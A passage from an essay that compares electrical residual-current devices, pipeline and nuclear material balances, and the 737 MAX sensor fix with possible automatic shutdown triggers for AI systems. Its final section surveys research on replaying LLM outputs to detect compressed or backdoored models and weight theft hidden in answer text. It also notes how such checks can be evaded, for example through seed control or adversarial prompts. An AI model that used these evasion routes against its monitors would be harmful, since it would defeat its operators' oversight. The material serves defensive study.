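| United States, 1999–2000, circuit breakers | 153 | 14.4% |
| United Kingdom, published 2007 | 607 | under 4% |

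The most careful study is the Danish Safety Technology Authority's *Field test of installed residual current devices in Denmark* (2009). Electricity company staff visiting homes to service meters passed a 30 mA fault current through each RCD and timed the trip. They were told not to press the test button or operate the switch beforehand, so that each device was tested in the condition it would have been in during a real accident. An RCD failed if any measured trip time exceeded 300 milliseconds.

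Among type AC devices, 10.9 per cent failed, compared with 2.0 per cent of type A. The authority attributes the difference mainly to age, because the two types have similar mechanisms and new Danish installations have had to use type A since 1994. But the staff did not record each device's age, so the data cannot fully separate the effects of age and type. Failure rates also varied by location, from 14.7 per cent in cellars to 4.9 per cent in hallways.

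An RCD may sit for years without moving, and its mechanism can stick. Dust gets in, and some manufacturers used a lubricating oil that hardened. A few of the Danish devices were too slow on the first test but came within the limit after one or two trips had loosened them. The authority thinks six of the failed devices would probably have worked if the householders had tested them regularly.

The American figures come from a manufacturers' survey that Greene (2004) reanalysed for CPSC in *Analysis of GFCI Data*. Home inspectors tested the GFCIs during routine house inspections. They found that 20.3 per cent of socket GFCIs did not work outdoors, compared with 3.8 per cent in kitchens. The failure rate was 2.9 per cent in buildings less than two years old and 13.5 per cent in buildings at least twenty years old. Greene warns that the true rates could be higher, because inspections usually precede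 a sale, when a house may be in better condition than average.

Electricians removed 90 of these GFCIs and sent them to Underwriters' Laboratories, where 56 per cent worked once they were wired correctly. A miswired GFCI protects a householder no better than a broken one, but the remedy is different.

The Electrical Safety Council's *RCDs put to the test* (2007) covered RCDs in British social housing. Fewer than 4 per cent failed, which is at most 24 devices. People had deliberately bypassed six of the failed devices to stop them tripping, which accounts for at least a quarter of the failures.

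An AI trigger could also go unused for years while engineers change the software around it. How often should they test that it actually stops the real system, not just that it sends a signal?

### What the test button leaves out

Safety bodies disagree about how often people should press an RCD's test button. In 2007 the Electrical Safety Council advised every three months, while BEAMA recommends every six months and CPSC at least once a month. Nearly all the householders in the British survey said they had never tested their RCD. Electrical Times' *Nearly half of Brits don’t know about a lifesaving home electrical safety* reports that in a later UK poll of 2,000 adults, only 16 per cent knew whether their home had one.

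Even regular use of the test button would miss many faults. In Denmark, staff pressed the button on 64 RCDs that had failed the measured test, and 39 of them tripped, so they appeared to work. Excluding six that the earlier tests had probably loosened, the button identified only 25 of 58 faulty devices, or 43 per cent. The authority attributes this to the button's current, which is 70 to 75 mA. An RCD whose threshold has drifted from 30 to 50 mA will pass this test but won't trip on a 40 mA shock. The button also produces purely alternating current, so it doesn't check whether a type A device can still detect pulses of direct current.

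The Electrical Safety Council, by contrast, believes that the test button would have revealed most if not all of the British failures. The faults in the two surveys may have been different. Some of the British devices had welded contacts, which prevent a trip at any current, whereas a drifting threshold matters only at small currents.

Faults that a test cannot detect accumulate over time. If 1 per cent of devices fail each year and nobody tests them, about 10 per cent are useless after ten years. If everyone ran a perfect test every six months and replaced failed devices at once, a fault would go unnoticed for three months on average, and only about 0.25 per cent of devices would be out of order at any moment. If the test detects only 43 per cent of faults, the other 57 per cent remain, and nearly 6 per cent of devices are useless after ten years. Testing more often hardly improves this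 figure. This raises the question of how closely a test of an AI trigger must resemble the smallest harmful event the trigger should catch.

If an installer swaps the incoming and outgoing wires on an American GFCI socket, the test button may still trip the device even though the socket's own outlets have no protection. CPSC's *Engineering Staff Position Paper on Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2001) describes this problem and also objects that a GFCI can keep supplying power after its protection has failed. The staff wanted manufacturers to design GFCIs that cannot be reset once the protection no longer works.

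Critics replied that people who lost their power would switch to another socket, perhaps one without a GFCI. The staff answered that this was speculative, while the unsafe failures were already happening, and proposed putting GFCIs on more circuits so that the other socket would be protected too. That is a fair answer, though the six bypassed RCDs in Britain suggest that the critics had a point about how people behave. CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) still argued for devices that test themselves and cut the power if they fail the test. Should an AI system also stop when its trigger fails a self-test, if its users can move their work to a system without a trigger?

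### Leakage without a fault

Even an installation with no fault has a small residual current, called *standing leakage*. Filters in electronic equipment pass a little current to earth by design. Cables also leak, because the live wire and the earth around it act as a weak capacitor, and the leakage grows with the cable's length. *Guidance Note 7*, from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), gives a limit of 2.5 mA for a mobile X-ray machine in normal use and 5 mA for a fixed one.

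These small currents add up at the RCD. If ten computers on a circuit each leak 2 mA, the residual is about 20 mA without any fault. Standards allow a 30 mA device to trip anywhere between 15 and 30 mA, so it could trip when someone plugs in an eleventh computer, or even sooner. Brief disturbances can also cause false trips. Many Danish householders found that their older type AC devices tripped during thunderstorms. Type A devices are much less prone to this. How much mismatch would accumulate in normal operation if one AI monitor covered thousands of machines?

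A false trip does more harm when one RCD protects a whole house, because a damp garden light can then cut power to the freezer and the lights on the stairs. IET's *Mythbusters #8* quotes the UK wiring rules, which require designers to divide an installation into circuits so that normal leakage won't trip an RCD, and to consider the hazard of losing a circuit such as the lighting.

North American practice went further and moved the protection to the socket. In the survey that Greene analysed, 94 per cent of GFCIs were built into sockets. When a GFCI in a bathroom socket trips, the hair dryer stops but the lights on other circuits stay on, and the householder has little wiring to search for the fault. Less wiring also means less standing leakage, so the American threshold of 5 mA causes fewer unwanted trips. The drawback is that this approach needs more devices, some of them in damp places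 where they deteriorate. Karels put the extra cost of a GFCI at about $5 per circuit in 2003. In an AI service, the equivalent choice is whether a trip should stop a single agent, all of one customer's agents or the whole service.

### Letting the smaller section trip first

When one RCD feeds another, a leak downstream of the second unbalances the current through both. The IET gives the example of a site cabin with its own 30 mA protection, powered from a socket with another 30 mA RCD. A fault in one appliance may trip the socket's RCD and cut power to the whole cabin.

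Engineers usually solve this by giving the outer device a higher threshold and a built-in delay, an arrangement they call selectivity. For instance, a 100 mA delayed RCD might protect a house's incoming supply, with 30 mA devices on the circuits indoors. If someone touches a live part of an appliance, the inner device cuts off that circuit, the leak ends, and the outer one stays closed. If the inner device is stuck, the outer one trips after its delay, provided the leak is large enough.

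The outer device's delay has to be longer than the inner device takes to clear a fault. Only the outer device, which is slower and less sensitive, protects the wiring between the two, so a 100 mA outer device might never trip when 60 mA flows through a person touching that wiring. How long could an outer AI trigger safely wait for an inner one when an agent can send many commands in a second?

### Where a false trip is the greater danger

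Since 2022, the UK wiring rules have required 30 mA protection for most sockets rated up to 32 A, but a designer may omit it if a documented risk assessment, involving an electrically skilled person, shows it is unnecessary. The exception does not cover sockets that untrained people or children are likely to use. The IET suggests that it may suit a socket feeding a server rack in a room where technicians are in charge and cable damage is unlikely. Voltimum, a trade site for electricians, published a harder case from a reader who had bought eleven 30 mA devices for dialysis machines and worried that a trip might harm a patient. An engineer at the certification body NICEIC replied that the rules allowed an exception but that omitting the protection was "a serious matter". Exempting an AI system from automatic shutdown raises similar questions about who should have the authority to do so and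 what they would have to put in writing.

IET guidance based on the 2015 edition of the wiring rules says that additional protection by an RCD "shall not be used" on the special supply that feeds life-support and surgical equipment. This supply comes from a transformer whose output wires are not connected to earth. If one wire touches an earthed part, very little current flows because there is almost no path back to the transformer, and equipment such as a ventilator keeps running. An insulation monitor detects the fault and raises an alarm, so staff can repair it before a second fault completes the path.

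An ordinary RCD would give some of these patients little protection anyway. When a wire or a fluid-filled tube leads directly to the heart, a current of 10 microamperes, one three-thousandth of the usual 30 mA threshold, has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing fibrillation or stopping the heart from pumping.

The exemption applies only to particular circuits, not the whole operating theatre. RCDs still protect the motors of fixed operating tables, X-ray units and other large equipment, because a patient can survive if these lose power. The insulation monitor makes the exemption tolerable because it detects the first fault without cutting the power. If an AI system were running something that must not stop suddenly, its designers would need to decide which functions a trigger could still cut off, and how to keep the rest safe while people looked for the fault.

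## Accident reports on balance checks in pipelines, nuclear plants and aircraft

A household RCD opens its contacts automatically. Pipelines and nuclear plants also compare what goes in with what comes out, but there a mismatch usually appears on a screen or in a report, and people have to decide what it means. In two well-documented accidents, they decided wrongly. In a third case, the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system acted on one sensor without checking it against another, and the redesign added the check. These cases illustrate how balance checks fail but give no failure rates, because official investigations seldom cover operators who notice a mismatch and stop in time.

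### Seventeen hours at Marshall, Michigan

The Canadian company Enbridge ran Line 6B, an oil pipeline from Indiana to Ontario, from a control room in Edmonton. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what happened in that control room in July 2010.

Enbridge's Material Balance System was a program that used pressure, temperature and density readings to calculate how much oil should be flowing through each section of the line. It compared the result with the flow measured by the meters. A large mismatch set off a "5-minute" alarm, and smaller ones set off 20-minute or two-hour alarms.

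At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, as operators were stopping the line for a planned ten-hour pause, the pipe split open in a wetland near Marshall. A 5-minute alarm appeared by 6:03. At 6:05 the analyst on duty attributed it to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe is too low. The alarm cleared within minutes and the operators stopped worrying, but it had cleared only because the oil had stopped moving, which left no flow to compare. The residual in a household circuit also falls to zero after an RCD trips, but the contacts stay open until somebody resets them.

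A new shift restarted the pumps at 4:04 the next morning. The first alarm came at 4:12, and another analyst gave the same explanation. The operator was less sure and told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." By about 5:00 the pumps were pushing in 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The shift leader had the line shut down at 5:03.

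The analyst told the on-call supervisor that the alarm was false, because the program was unreliable when a line contained vapour. The supervisor suggested trying again, and the second restart, from 7:20 to 7:52, produced more alarms. At 10:16 a leader on the next shift asked whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The regional manager thought this unnecessary because nobody had phoned to complain, and was willing to let the control room start the line a third time. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but the calls had not reached Enbridge. At 11:17 a gas company worker rang to report oil in a creek, and a minute later Enbridge closed valves on either side of the break.

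The pipe had spilled 843,444 gallons. Enbridge had pumped in 81 per cent of that during the two restarts.

### A gap in the oil or a hole in the pipe

Column separation was not an absurd explanation. Unlike an appliance, which doesn't store charge, a pipeline can store oil, and this adds a term to the balance:

volume in − volume out = volume leaked + increase in volume stored

If part of the pipe has emptied, oil pumped in at one end fills the gap before any comes out at the other, so for a while a gap produces the same residual as a leak. Once the gap fills, the pressure rises. The shift leader estimated that this would take about 20 minutes. After nearly an hour, the pressure leaving the Marshall pumping station had never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch, compared with 486 shortly before the accident. The staff still attributed the residual to a gap, even though their prediction could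 distinguish a gap from a leak and had failed.

The analysts may have been right that the pipe contained a void. A rupture drains oil and leaves a void behind, so the program would have indicated column separation whether or not a rupture was the cause. The ground around Marshall was fairly flat, which made a void without a rupture less likely.

Enbridge had written rules for this situation. In 1991 its staff blamed column separation and instrument error for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then told operators to shut down any line whose behaviour they could not explain within ten minutes. Under another rule, they had to treat a gap of more than 10 per cent between the volumes pumped and received as a confirmed leak. Nearly two-thirds of the oil pumped during the first restart was missing, even if the pumps averaged only half their final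 rate. But the shift leader was following a draft procedure under which the ten minutes began only after the estimated refilling time. The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2012), stated in a violation notice that the imbalance had passed Enbridge's thresholds and that the company had not followed its suspected-leak procedure.

False alarms help to explain why. In 2010, staff called the analysts about balance alarms an average of 1.6 to 4.2 times per shift, and one analyst estimated that column separation caused three in five of those calls. Kuprewicz, a pipeline-safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. But experience of the whole network was a poor guide to Line 6B, where the NTSB found only three alarms that staff had attributed to column separation, all since October 2009 and none near Marshall.

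It was also unclear who was responsible for the decision. The operator had the authority to stop the line but relied on the analyst's judgment. The analyst told investigators that it was the operator's job to work out from the pressures whether there was a leak.

### Who notices pipeline leaks first

Marshall was an extreme case, but leak-detection software is often not the first to reveal a leak. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), written for the regulator, covers operators' reports of 197 releases of oil and other hazardous liquids along US pipeline routes between January 2010 and July 2012. Leak-detection software or control-room data gave the first sign of 23 releases. Members of the public were the first to notice 45, and local staff and contractors 38. For 32 releases, the operators did not say who was first.

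Balance programs and similar software were working during 86 of the releases and helped to detect 17 of them. The ordinary pressure and flow readings in the control room helped in a slightly larger share of cases, 43 out of 152.

The software may be better at catching large leaks than these figures suggest. The releases ranged from less than half a gallon to the Marshall spill, and a balance check on a large pipeline could not detect the smallest. Two industry associations, API/AOPL (2012), objected that a draft of the study reviewed past incidents only in outline, without assessing whether detection would have reduced the harm in each. The operators' data also contain errors. The study lists Enbridge's balance software as not functional during the Marshall spill, although the NTSB found that its alarms had sounded repeatedly.

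Metering error grows with the flow, as it does in power grids. Line 6B carried about 11.9 million gallons a day, so an error of 1 per cent would hide a leak of 119,000 gallons a day. Shaw and colleagues conclude that a high-volume pipeline is naturally exposed to large spills.

Operators usually shut the pipeline down quickly once they knew about a release. The study could calculate a delay between discovery and shutdown in 68 cases, and the delay was under 15 minutes in 32 of them. In another 47 cases, the operator reported the same time for discovery and shutdown. The reports do not record how long the liquid had been escaping before anyone noticed.

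### The missing liquor at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved spent reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. A pipe carried the radioactive liquor into a hanging tank, where staff weighed and sampled it. Years of swaying cracked the pipe. Liquor leaked onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell before reaching the tank, so the measurements there did not include it.

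After each batch of fuel, or campaign, accountants compared the nuclear material that had arrived with the amount the plant had recovered. The two figures normally agreed to within 0.45 per cent. Nuclear Engineering International gives these results from the operator's own board of inquiry:

| Campaign | Difference | When staff had the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July–3 August 2004 | 0.59%, later 3.9% | About August 2004; 13 April 2005 |
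| 9 September 2004–29 January 2005 | 3% | 17 March 2005 |
| 31 January–25 February 2005 | 9% | 14 April 2005 |

An independent check confirmed the 3 per cent figure in March, but staff blamed the complicated arithmetic. A meeting five days later reached a similar view, partly because early figures for the third campaign showed no significant loss. Everyone the board interviewed had thought a loss this large must be a paperwork error, because they could not conceive of a leak on that scale in such a modern plant. Managers requested a camera inspection only after the April results. The operations team did not know the reason for the inspection and put it off over a weekend. The plant shut down on 19 April, 33 days after the first clear mismatch, and the camera revealed the liquor the next day.

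About 83 cubic metres of liquor had escaped. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, which summarises the UK regulator's investigation, puts the contents at about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including about 160 kg of plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) gives about 19 metric tons, the figure the board of inquiry reported for uranium alone. The liquor stayed inside the cell and harmed nobody, and the operator recovered it. The company pleaded guilty to breaking its licence conditions and paid a £500,000 fine.

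More direct warnings had been available for months. The regulator dates the start of the leak to before 28 August 2004, because a sample taken that day from a sump (a collecting pit in the cell floor) contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. The sump should have held only dilute acid. The laboratory's computer link was down, so staff faxed the result, and nobody entered it in the plant's system until after the leak was discovered. The sump's level gauge was also stuck. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study for the Royal Academy of Engineering, that the gauge had been in "low" alarm for 85 per cent of its operating time since 2000. Supervisors had grown used to the alarm, and the plant's safety case treated only a "high" alarm as a sign of a leak.

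The balance revealed the leak when the dedicated leak detectors failed, because it did not depend on them. But it was very slow. Livens and Bodel point out that it was meant to show that nobody had diverted nuclear material, not to monitor the plant, and that the figures could take over a month to prepare. The safety case had assumed that staff would detect a leak within days. Stopping promptly on 17 March would probably have saved little liquor, since the company's calculation attributed roughly the whole loss to the three campaigns, the last of which had ended on 25 February.

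### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants call their residual *material unaccounted for*. The UK government's *Draft Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018) define it as the difference between the physical inventory of an area and its book inventory. With the sign chosen so that missing material gives a positive number, it is

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The bracket is the stock expected from the books, and the closing stock is what staff measure. A figure of zero may hide a theft offset by an error in the other direction. A positive figure may mean theft, a leak, a deposit inside a pipe, a poor measurement or a slip in the books, so British ministers could publish figures for missing material without implying that anyone had stolen it. An answer in Hansard (2004), the record of the UK Parliament, cites the European Commission's finding that the evaluation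 of the 2002 figures had produced no evidence of diversion.

Plants set a threshold, called an action level, above which they must investigate. The threshold depends on the uncertainty of the measurements, which is hard to establish. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Springfields Works* (2026) describes an inspection in which inspectors examined the statistics behind one fuel plant's action levels. They rated the plant's operating and accounting records amber and its accounting reports green.

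A thief needs a fixed amount of plutonium, but the measurement error grows with the amount that passes through the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg as its benchmark for the plutonium needed to make one bomb. THORP's weighing tank held 23 cubic metres of liquor at 250 grams of uranium per litre, or about 5,750 kg in total. Spent fuel typically contains about one part plutonium to 95 parts uranium, so a full tank held roughly 60 kg of plutonium. If the plant's normal margin of 0.45 per cent also applied to plutonium, the error on one tank would be 0.27 kg, far less than 8 kg.

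What happens over many tanks depends on the kind of error. If each tank's error were independent, the total after 30 tanks would grow only with the square root of the number:

0.27 × √30 ≈ 1.5 kg

If the error came from a scale that always read slightly high, the errors would simply add up:

0.27 × 30 ≈ 8.1 kg

In the second case, the uncertainty after 30 tanks would exceed the amount inspectors want to detect, even though each measurement was accurate to within half a per cent. After 300 tanks, the uncertainty would equal the amount of material needed for ten bombs.

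Calculating the balance more often reduces the throughput each balance covers, and with it the error. But a thief can then take a little in each period, and even a cumulative-sum test can't distinguish a small, steady theft from a small, steady bias in the scale. To tell them apart, the plant needs a better scale or an independent check on it.

### The 737 MAX and its second sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the engbeds' casings made the aircraft less stable in pitch just before a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing additional lift. Pilots could pull the nose up the last few degrees more easily than the certification rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air.

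The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. When that sensor read falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after takeoff, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The two crashes killed 346 people (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX return to service*). In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2020) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. The next two were MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its commands, and its excessive power over the tail.

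MCAS did not compare the two sensors, so there was no residual for anyone to misread. Some aircraft could warn pilots that the sensors disagreed, but Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* says the warning came only with an optional gauge.

The revised software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stops using both, regardless of which one is wrong, and the pilots fly without MCAS. The warning now works on every aircraft.

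The comparison could still miss a common-cause failure of both sensors, but another change offers some protection, much as a fuse does beside an RCD. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack. According to Jalopnik, this limit does not reset when pilots use their own trim switches.

### An alarm or an automatic trip

At Marshall a person had to act on the residual to shut down the pipeline, whereas the revised 737 MAX responds to its residual automatically. In the pipeline study, Shaw and colleagues argue for keeping people involved. They describe a sequence of detection, confirmation and shutdown. Most leak alarms rest on indirect signs, such as an odd pressure or a volume imbalance, which often have other causes. Shaw and colleagues think the industry relies too much on technology and expects a leak alarm to be as clear-cut as a simple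 factory alarm. They recommend independent detection systems, checklists of other possible causes and better training.

If every alarm call to Enbridge's analysts in 2010 had stopped a pipeline, the company would have had roughly 1,200 to 3,100 stoppages that year. Somebody in the control room would very likely have disabled the trip before long, as some British tenants did with their RCDs.

Requiring confirmation also has risks. The staff at Marshall and THORP saw a large mismatch, knew of a harmless explanation that had often been true before, and asked for proof of the dangerous one while the system kept running. The NTSB had already studied this problem in 2005, after several accidents in which controllers missed a leak despite signs of it on their screens.

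On paper, Enbridge's ten-minute rule required staff to stop pumping unless they could explain the mismatch. An automatic version could have blocked restarts on Line 6B after a 5-minute alarm until someone had checked the pipe. It would not have prevented the rupture or the loss of the first 160,000 gallons, but it could have kept the other 683,000 in the tanks. Column-separation alarms would have triggered it only three times on that line in the preceding nine months. Instrument faults would have triggered it some more, so how much pumping would have been lost is uncertain. Even so, a rule tailored to one line looks far less disruptive than the figure for the whole network suggests.

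The check before a restart also has to use evidence from outside the balance calculation. Enbridge's staff kept going back to the same program and analysts, when a walk along the pipe or a call to the local fire service would have settled the question. If a residual trigger stopped an AI agent, engineers would learn little by asking the monitoring team whether the alarm was valid. They would do better to inspect the files and accounts the agent could have changed.

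### When switching off is safe

A house is usually safer after an RCD trips, but cutting the power is not enough to make other systems safe. When a pipeline breaks, oil keeps draining out after the pumps stop, until someone closes valves on both sides of the break. During the planned shutdown at Marshall, closed valves isolated a 75-mile stretch that included the break. The next morning, staff closed valves that reduced the isolated stretch to less than three miles. Shutting down also disturbs the system. The NTSB traced the rupture to cracks that Enbridge had left unrepaired, but the pipe gave way about 45 seconds after an operator raised the pressure at a downstream valve as part of the shutdown.

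At THORP, stopping the flow of fuel was safe but expensive. Nuclear Engineering International reported lost revenue of £1 million a day after the leak. Losses of that size give managers a strong reason to suspect an error in the balance calculation before they suspect a leak.

An airliner can't stop in flight, so when MCAS becomes untrustworthy, the 737 MAX redesign disables only that function. This is acceptable because the rest of the aircraft can do without it. Leeham News describes the aircraft as perfectly flyable near the stall for a pilot who knows about the quirk, though that was not good enough for certification. Flying without MCAS is therefore tolerable for the rest of one flight, with a warning lit and a trained crew at the controls, but not routinely.

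AI systems will differ in the same way. An agent that drafts reports can stop at any moment, and the report will just be late. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave them split between two systems if it stopped abruptly. A trigger for that agent might withdraw its permission to delete or send anything but let it finish the copy in progress. The hospital would also need staff who had practised completing the move by hand before the trigger fired.

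## Experiments that replay an AI model's output and compare

Operators of pipelines and reprocessing plants can compare the amount of material that enters with the amount that leaves. Text is not conserved in this way, but a company that runs an AI model can compute the same answer twice. It records the customer's request and the server's answer, reruns the model on a machine it trusts, and checks whether the outputs match. They should match whatever the customer asked for. This *replay* is the closest thing to an RCD that researchers have tested on AI systems.

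### How a seed fixes the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Always taking the most probable token tends to make text repetitive, so the software usually draws one at random according to the probabilities. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed.

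A common way to make the draw, Gumbel-Max sampling, adds a random offset to each logit and takes the token with the largest total:

total for token i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the token's logit and g_i is its offset, which depends only on the seed and the position. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The offsets follow a distribution that makes the chance of picking each token equal to its probability under the model.

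Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the only candidates are "mat", "sofa" and "roof", with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 55, 33 and 12 per cent. If the seed gives offsets of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.2, and "sofa" wins by 0.3. Any machine with the same model, text and seed should also produce "sofa", even though the choice looks random to the customer.

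The trusted machine passes the whole recorded answer through the model at once instead of generating it again. It works out which token the seed prescribed at each position, given the recorded text before it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say this is often three to five times as fast as generating the text. This method also keeps one mismatch from affecting later comparisons. If the server wrote "mat" where the seed prescribed "sofa", the check records a mismatch and continues from "mat", as the server did.

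### Rounding errors as standing leakage

Two machines that have not been tampered with sometimes produce different outputs from the same computation, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

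The order changes with the server's workload, because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up their sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch size as the largest source of differences between runs. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a chip that repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times gives the same result to the last bit. But when the lab sent one request to a large model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, it got 80 different answers, a result that Karvonen and colleagues quote.

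Rounding shifts a logit only slightly, so it usually changes which token is chosen only when two totals are nearly tied. If "sofa" had 2.4001 and "mat" 2.4000, a tiny error could reverse their order. These harmless mismatches are like the standing leakage in a building's wiring, and their rate also depends on the installation. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) requested 1,000 answers from OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same prompt and seed. They arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever two answers diverge, and about 5 per cent of the points in it were forks. When they ran a small model on their own machine, only 0.2 per cent were.

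### Detecting a compressed model

Many companies sell access to models whose weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, are public. A company can save money by compressing the weights, such as by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, and the customer may notice only that the answers seem worse. Karvonen and colleagues designed a replay check to detect such changes.

They score each token by how far its total falls short of the winner's:

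δ = (largest total) − (total of the token the server sent)

A matching token scores zero. In the earlier example, sending "mat" instead of "sofa" scores 0.3 and sending "roof" scores 2.2, so a near-tie counts for much less than a token that was far behind. The check caps extreme scores, averages the rest over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set using honest machines.

The team tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. Some runs had no deliberate fault but used different chips or software. Others had one deliberate fault, such as compressed weights, a wrong seed or a slightly wrong temperature.

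On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest and most difficult of the three, the check separated the 4-bit model from the honest one almost perfectly with 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. The AUC, which is the probability that a random sample from the 4-bit model scores higher than one from the honest model, was 99.93 per cent at that length. A stricter version, which counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.0 at 1,000.

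The check needs hundreds of tokens because the compressed model produced the prescribed token 93 per cent of the time. An answer of a few words provides almost no evidence, just as a single reading from two noisy ammeters can't confirm a small leak.

Smaller faults took longer to detect. It took about 10,000 tokens to reliably detect that the model's working memory was being stored less precisely. On the Qwen model, the standard check missed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the healthy baseline included several types of hardware. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough. Allowing for more kinds of healthy variation hides small faults, as percentage restraint does in a transformer relay.

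What counted as healthy was partly a matter of judgement. One legitimate software package produced mismatches about as large as those from the less precise working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the baseline and say that users have to decide whether to accept such differences. Electrical engineers faced a similar decision when they chose between trip thresholds of 5 and 30 mA.

The team also tried comparing the model's internal numbers instead of its words. This was a quicker and better way to detect the 4-bit model, needing only two tokens, because the internal numbers differ even when the chosen word is the same. But it was worse at detecting a tampered answer because it couldn't verify the choice of words. A dishonest company could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit internal numbers that match.

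### Mismatches without a cause

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the check on five companies that offered the same Llama model to the public. Two had scores consistent with the configurations they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two used an older template for formatting customers' requests, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score showed that a company was running something other than the reference, but someone still had to find out why.

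Attackers can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision and turns malicious once compressed. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested a replay check on such models. The check flagged them, but it also flagged honest 4-bit models as adversarial. Both kinds of model differ from the full-precision reference, and the size of the mismatch did not show which were dangerous.

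Rinberg and colleagues see an advantage in the check's inability to tell causes apart, because a check meant to catch thieves will also find bugs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A replay on a machine without the fault should have produced many mismatches, but engineers would still have had to find the faulty code, just as a householder has to find the damp cable after an RCD trips.

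### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues were mainly concerned with the theft of a model's weights, which would let the thief run the model without its owner's permission. An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. A company can limit uploads from its data centre, as Anthropic has done, but it still has to send customers their answers. In a plain-language summary of the work, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such servers produce around a terabyte of text a day.

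In one design, a gateway outside the server logs each request, the answer and the random seed used to generate it. A separate machine replays a random sample of the answers, and security staff review any large discrepancies. Sampling reduces the computing needed. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, replaying 460 answers gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

The study does not try to guess how a thief would encode the data. It limits what any encoding could carry. If the check would accept N different tokens at some position, the thief can convey at most

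log₂ N bits

by choosing among them. With one acceptable token there is no choice, and log₂ 1 = 0. With two, the limit is one bit. With a whole vocabulary to choose from, it is about 16 bits.

Using 500 prompts from real conversations, the team measured this limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B at less than 0.5 per cent of the unrestricted capacity, or about 0.08 bits per token, so the thief would need at least 200 times as much text. The team estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In that time, staff might discover the intruder by other means, and the model would lose some of its value.

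That estimate was for ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find prompts less favourable to the defender. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) later put the slowdown at 60 to 118 times in adverse conditions. A delay of two to four months is still useful, but it leaves much less time for an investigation. The rate of false flags is also unclear, because the original study gives it as 0.01 in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. On a busy service, reviewers could keep up with the false flags at the lower rate but not at the higher one, which is 100 times as large.

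The limit holds only if the log is complete and safe from tampering, and the intruder cannot control the replay machine, know which answers it will check, or influence the seeds. An intruder who could pick the seeds could send information through that choice while every token still matched. These conditions are demanding, but the replay machine is easier to protect than the server because it can be slow, run simple code and have almost no connection to the outside world.

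This design does not stop the server automatically. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that staff could slow down a suspicious customer's output or isolate a machine. They also mention holding back each answer until it passes the check and regenerating it if it fails. That would be much closer to an RCD, because a failed comparison would block the output automatically, but every customer would have to wait for the replay.

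### Betting against a healthy server

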